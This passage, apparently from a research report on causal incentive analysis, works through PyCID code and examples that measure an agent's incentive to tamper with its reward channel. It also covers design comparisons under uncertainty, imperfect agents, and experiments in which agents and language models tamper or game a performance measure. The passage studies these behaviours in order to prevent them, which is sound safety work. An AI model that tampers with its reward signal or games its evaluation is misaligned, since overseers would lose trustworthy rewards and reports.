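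A second library can provide an independent check, but only if it uses the same convention for what information is available at each decision. PyAgrum's *Influence Diagram and LIMIDS* explains that the library represents ordinary influence diagrams and LIMIDs (limited-memory influence diagrams) with one kind of diagram, and that the solver determines which of the two it is. In an ordinary influence diagram, a later decision can depend on everything observed at earlier ones, whereas in a LIMID it can depend only on the variables with arrows into it. An analyst who computes the value of control by turning $X$ into a decision needs the LIMID version, because the ordinary version gives the last row of the table.

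The size of an instrumental control incentive (ICI) has to be coded by hand. Fox and colleagues listed it as a likely extension, to follow once PyCID supported structural causal models, and the later release notes mention neither. The simplest method is to give the agent two copies of its decision, as described earlier. The following code does this for the tampering model:

```python
import pycid

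def eu(d, r, q, M):
    cid = pycid.CID(
        [("EW", "W"), ("D", "W"), ("EX", "X"),
         ("W", "U"), ("X", "U")],
        decisions=["D"], utilities=["U"])
    cid.add_cpds(
        EW=pycid.bernoulli(0.8), EX=pycid.bernoulli(q),
        D=[0, 1],
        W=lambda EW, D: (1 - D) * EW,
        X=lambda EX: r * EX,
        U=lambda W, X: (1 - X) * W + X * M)
    return cid.expected_utility(context={"D": d})
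```

Here `d` is what the agent does (0 for work, 1 for tampering) and `r` is the decision that the channel responds to. With $q=0.9$ and $M=1$, the four combinations should give:

| | Channel responds to work | Channel responds to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Agent tampers | 0 | 0.9 |

The agent can reach only the two cells in which both copies agree, so $V^*$ is the larger of their values, 0.9. The other measures come from the first column and match the earlier results. The natural indirect effect is the column's smaller value minus $V^*$, which is −0.9. The loss from frozen influence is $V^*$ minus the column's larger value, which is 0.1.

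The noise has its own nodes, `EW` and `EX`, so that it stays the same when `r` changes. When other variables lie between the decision and $X$, the program needs a second copy of each, computed from `r` and the same noise. Drawing fresh noise for the copies gives a different quantity, a mistake that would show in the coin model used earlier to explain the identification problem but not in the tampering model.

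PyCID also has a function for total effects, but it is not a substitute for calculating the indirect effect. The total effect of switching from tampering to work is $0.8-0.9=-0.1$, a ninth of the indirect effect.

Several results from earlier sections make good automatic tests. PyCID can generate random diagrams with random probabilities, and in every one of them:

- the value of control should be at least zero and at least the value of do,
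- the indirect effect should be zero when the alternative is the optimal decision itself,
- the loss from frozen influence should be no greater than the fall in utility that the indirect effect records for the same baseline,
- adding a constant to the utility should change none of the measures.

Random tables don't specify the noise, so the second and third tests should use variables that the decision affects only through a direct arrow. A failed test means that the code is wrong, but the tests don't check whether the model is right.

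### Arrows that predict without causing

Suppose a log entry appears exactly when the reward channel has been altered. In one diagram, the decision affects the channel $X$, and the channel affects both the log $L$ and the utility:

$$D \to X \to L, \qquad X \to U.$$

In another, tampering writes the log entry and the log entry alters the channel:

$$D \to L \to X \to U.$$

With the work node unchanged and $L = X$ in both, the two diagrams give the same probabilities for everything under every policy. But with $M=1$ and $q=0.5$, the value of control over the log is 0 in the first diagram and 0.2 in the second. With $q=0.9$, freezing the log would lose the agent nothing in the first and 0.1 in the second. An analyst with the wrong diagram would therefore guard the log and leave the channel open.

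The earlier example from the appendix to Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper has the same problem. The risk is greatest for diagrams taken from decision analysis, where the weaker causal condition is common, as Everitt and colleagues note in the 2019 paper. PyCID doesn't guard against this problem, because it uses the same class to represent statistical and causal diagrams.

To reveal the error, one has to change the log itself, for example by deleting the entry, and see whether the reward changes. Better predictions will not reveal it, nor will an experiment that assigns the decision at random. In a simulator, one can easily test every arrow by setting the parent by hand, holding the child's other parents fixed, and checking whether the child responds as the model predicts.

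### Utilities in different units

Multiplying an agent's utility by a positive number $c$ multiplies all the measures by $c$ but leaves the agent's optimal policies unchanged. With $M=10$ and $q=0.1$, the tampering agent's loss from frozen influence is 0.2, twice the loss with $M=1$ and $q=0.9$. If an engineer divides all the rewards in the first system by ten to fit them between 0 and 1, its loss falls to 0.02, a fifth of the second system's, although neither agent would act differently.

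The comparison makes sense only if something is equally valuable in both systems, which here can be a completed task. Both systems assigned a completed task a utility of 1 before the engineer's change, and one of them assigned it only 0.1 afterwards, so the loss measured in tasks is still a fifth of a task.

Sometimes two designs have no common unit, as when one recommender maximises clicks and another maximises viewing time. Signs and zeros still mean the same thing in both, and so do ratios, such as the share of the available influence that the agent already uses. One can also compare the systems by their effects on people, such as how many users each would polarise.

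### Where one variable ends and the next begins

The tampering model has separate nodes for the task and the reward channel. Another analyst might draw a single node for both and call it "outcome". The agent and its surroundings are the same, but with $M=1$ one of the measures changes a great deal:

| Measure | $q=0.5$, separate | $q=0.5$, merged | $q=0.9$, separate | $q=0.9$, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
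| Value of control | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Natural indirect effect | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Loss from frozen influence | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After the merger, all of the decision's effects pass through one node, so the indirect effect becomes the total effect of switching to the other decision. At $q=0.5$, this changes the effect from positive to negative, because an altered channel would help an agent that kept working, but an agent that actually tampered would have to give up the task.

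The other two measures stay the same because, with these particular numbers, the best possible utility is 1 whether the agent controls the channel or the whole outcome. If an altered channel gave a utility of only 0.9, control over the channel would be worth 0.1 at $q=0.5$, while control over the merged node would be worth 0.2, because the agent could also guarantee a completed task.

The loss stays the same because an agent with a frozen channel chooses to work, which is also the baseline. When the agent would adapt differently, merging removes that option. For example, the first content recommender has a loss of −1 click with a political baseline, because it can switch to apolitical posts while its users stay agitated. If one node contains both the users' opinions and the direct appeal of the posts, freezing it leaves the recommender nothing to adapt, and the loss is 0.

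Each thing the designers want the agent to leave alone should therefore have its own node. A report of a result should include the diagram used and, if another reasonable diagram gives a different answer, that answer too.

### Comparing two designs over ranges

Designers rarely know how likely tampering is to succeed. Suppose they are choosing between two designs in which a completed task is worth 1 and honest work succeeds with probability 0.8. In design A, an altered channel is also worth 1, and tampering succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.95. In design B, an altered channel is worth 10, but tampering succeeds with a probability of only 0.01 to 0.1.

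| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of control | 0.05 to 0.2 | 9.0 to 9.2 |
| Loss from frozen influence | 0 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.2 |
| The agent tampers if $q$ is above | 0.8 | 0.08 |

A ranking is robust if it holds for every plausible combination of the unknown values. B has a far higher value of control than A whatever the probabilities are, so this ranking is robust, but it mostly reflects the utility of 10 from an altered channel. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) makes the general point that a positive value of control does not directly show whether an agent will behave safely.

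The loss from frozen influence is closer to what the designers want to know, but it gives no robust ranking of A and B. Only A's agent tampers if $q$ is 0.9 in A and 0.05 in B, but only B's does if $q$ is 0.7 in A and 0.09 in B.

The ranking of two designs can be certain even when their ranges overlap, because the designs may share an unknown value. Suppose that in two other designs tampering yields 0.9 and 1.0 on average, and that the probability of honest success is the same for both but could be anything from 0.5 to 0.85. The losses then run from 0.05 to 0.4 in the first design and from 0.15 to 0.5 in the second. These ranges overlap heavily, but the second loss is 0.1 higher at every value of the shared probability. One should therefore compute the difference between the designs at each setting of the shared values and look at the range of the differences.

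When the ranking is not robust, we can assign probabilities to the values in each range. If, for illustration, every value in each range is equally likely and the two values of $q$ are independent, A's agent tampers with probability 1/3 and B's with probability 2/9. The average loss is 0.025 for A and 0.022 for B, so A looks slightly worse on average, although B looks worse in the worst case. In about 52% of cases neither agent tampers and both losses are zero. A's loss is higher in about 29% of cases and B's in about 19%. The difference in average loss is so small that it could easily disappear under other assumptions about the ranges.

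Reporting the thresholds is more useful because they show which measurement would help. If security testing showed that tampering with B succeeds less than 8% of the time, B's agent would have no reason to tamper, and A could at best match B on this measure. The thresholds also show how to repair each design. Raising the success rate of honest work to 95% would remove the incentive in A over the whole range. In B, honest work would have to succeed every time, so lowering the payoff or making tampering harder makes more sense.

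The calculation changes if the agent is as uncertain as its designers, which it may be. An agent that doesn't know $q$ acts on the average of $q$, which is 0.725 in A and 0.055 in B. Tampering then yields 0.725 in A and 0.55 in B, so neither agent tampers and both losses are zero. The average losses of 0.025 and 0.022 apply only if the agent knows the true value of $q$. Designers can model the agent's ignorance by making $q$ a chance node with no arrow into the decision. Their own ignorance belongs outside the model, and they account for it by solving the model once for each value of $q$. Putting their ignorance inside the model would make both designs look safe. This mistake matters most when the agent can test the channel before it decides, because it can then find out whether tampering is worthwhile.

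### Several decisions

The value of control extends easily to models with several decisions. One optimises all the decisions together, first in the original model and then with the best rule for $X$, and takes the difference in expected utility. PyCID can solve such models, but its tests for incentives use the single-decision criteria. Fox and colleagues listed the extension to several decisions as future work.

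Measuring influence also requires specifying which decisions the variable stops responding to. In Carey's example, a lock opens when two digits are both 9. Suppose the baseline for each digit is 8. If the lock responds as though the second digit were 8, it stays shut and the agent loses 1. The agent also loses 1 if the lock responds as though the first digit, or both digits, were 8. Adding the separate losses for the two digits would give 2, although opening the lock is worth only 1.

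When either of two decisions is enough, measuring each one separately understates the total incentive, as it did with the two sensors. If each of two buttons opens a door, an agent loses nothing if the door stops responding to one of them, but loses the full value of controlling the door if it stops responding to both. The safest way to measure the total is therefore to treat the whole plan as a single decision.

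The number of possible plans makes the calculation difficult. A recommender that chooses between two posts a hundred times has $2^{100}$ fixed sequences to compare, and even more plans if its choices can depend on how users react. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* shows how to split such problems into stages. In its main example, a consumer decides how much to spend now and save for a second period. The best choice in the second period is to spend everything, which gives a value for each possible level of savings. The consumer can then use these values to choose first-period spending, without planning both periods at once.

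This method needs more computation when it calculates the loss from frozen influence. To hold a later variable at the value it would take under a baseline plan, the program has to track two histories, the actual one and the one that the baseline would have produced with the same noise. A model with 1,000 possible states at each step may then need up to a million pairs of states, which is still far fewer than the number of plans.

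The same paper adds explicit constraints, so an agent's available choices can depend on earlier events. Without them, a modeller might rule out an impossible choice by giving it a utility of −1,000. This works for finding the optimal policy, which avoids the penalty, but it can distort the indirect effect. Suppose the consumer has 2 units of money and plans to spend 1 in each period. If savings alone respond to the plan "spend everything now", the consumer reaches the second period with nothing and still tries to spend 1. The indirect effect is then about −1,000, purely because of the penalty. With an explicit constraint, the modeller has to specify what the consumer would do instead.

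### Agents that are not optimal

The indirect effect extends easily to an imperfect agent because its formula works with any policy, including the one the agent actually follows. The loss from frozen influence is harder to extend because it requires knowing what the agent would do if it could no longer influence the variable. For a trained system, this may mean retraining it in an environment where the variable doesn't respond to its actions.

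A simple model of an imperfect agent shows what can go wrong. Let the tampering agent choose the better option more often but not always, so that

$$P(\text{tamper}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(qM - 0.8)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ determines how erratic the agent is. Take $M=1$ and $\tau = 0.1$. When $q=0.9$, tampering is better by 0.1 and the agent does it 73% of the time. When $q=0.5$, tampering is worse by 0.3, but the agent still does it almost 5% of the time. A loss of zero for an optimal agent therefore doesn't mean that a real agent will never tamper.

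The imperfect agent can even do better without the influence, in which case its own loss is negative. With the channel frozen at its response to work, tampering is so obviously useless that the agent hardly ever tries it, and it gets 0.7997 on average. It gets only 0.786 when $q=0.5$ and it can alter the channel. A more extreme case is Metoyer's agents with a free reset button, almost all of which failed to learn their task. For such agents, one should report what they gain or lose in practice next to the figure for an optimal agent.

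Units also matter more here. Multiplying the utility by ten doesn't change an optimal agent's choice, but if $\tau$ stays the same, it makes the imperfect agent tamper more than 99.9% of the time at $q=0.9$.

Another approach is to put the agent's limits into the model. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* does this for agents that are "resource rational", meaning they make the best choice after subtracting a penalty for thinking. If the penalty for finding out how to tamper is 0.05, the loss at $q=0.9$ falls from 0.1 to 0.05. All the definitions apply unchanged, but somebody has to estimate the penalty.

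### Whether computed incentives predict behaviour

Of the earlier experiments, Metoyer's comes closest to directly testing whether calculated incentives predict behaviour. The calculation gave roughly the price that would discourage tampering, but not how the agents would behave at lower prices. In Roth and colleagues' games, the language models' behaviour also mostly changed in the direction that the tampering model predicts, but it differed widely between models. Calculated incentives have therefore predicted the direction of a change in behaviour better than how often a particular system will misbehave.

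In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) makes the related argument that an incentive can affect a personal AI agent only if it enters the agent's decision problem, so persuasive words in a prompt do not count. In 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks, wording the prompt as an incentive had no detectable effect on success. A policy that changed the resources the agent received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su calculates that the extra spending gives a better return only on tasks where the agent would otherwise succeed less than 21% of the time.

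The first result fits the idea that an agent ignores a promised reward with no path to its utility, but a small effect could have gone undetected in 240 runs. The second result is weaker evidence about incentives, because more resources can improve an agent's performance without strengthening its incentives. Su also reports that the full scheme cut gaming of the performance measure from 33.3% to 11.5% in a simulation, but the simulated agents were designed to respond to incentives. Su did not calculate the value of control or the size of an ICI, so the experiment can't show whether either predicts behaviour.

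A more direct test would vary the payoff and the probability of success together. With $M=1$ and $q=0.9$, the tampering agent has a value of control of 0.1 and a loss from frozen influence of 0.1. With $M=10$ and $q=0.09$, the loss is the same but the value of control is 9.1. The loss would be the better predictor if trained agents tampered equally often in both settings, but if they tampered more in the second, the size of the payoff would matter separately from the loss. The experiment would have to allow for learning, since an agent in the second setting needs about eleven attempts on average for tampering to succeed once, and it may stop tampering before then.
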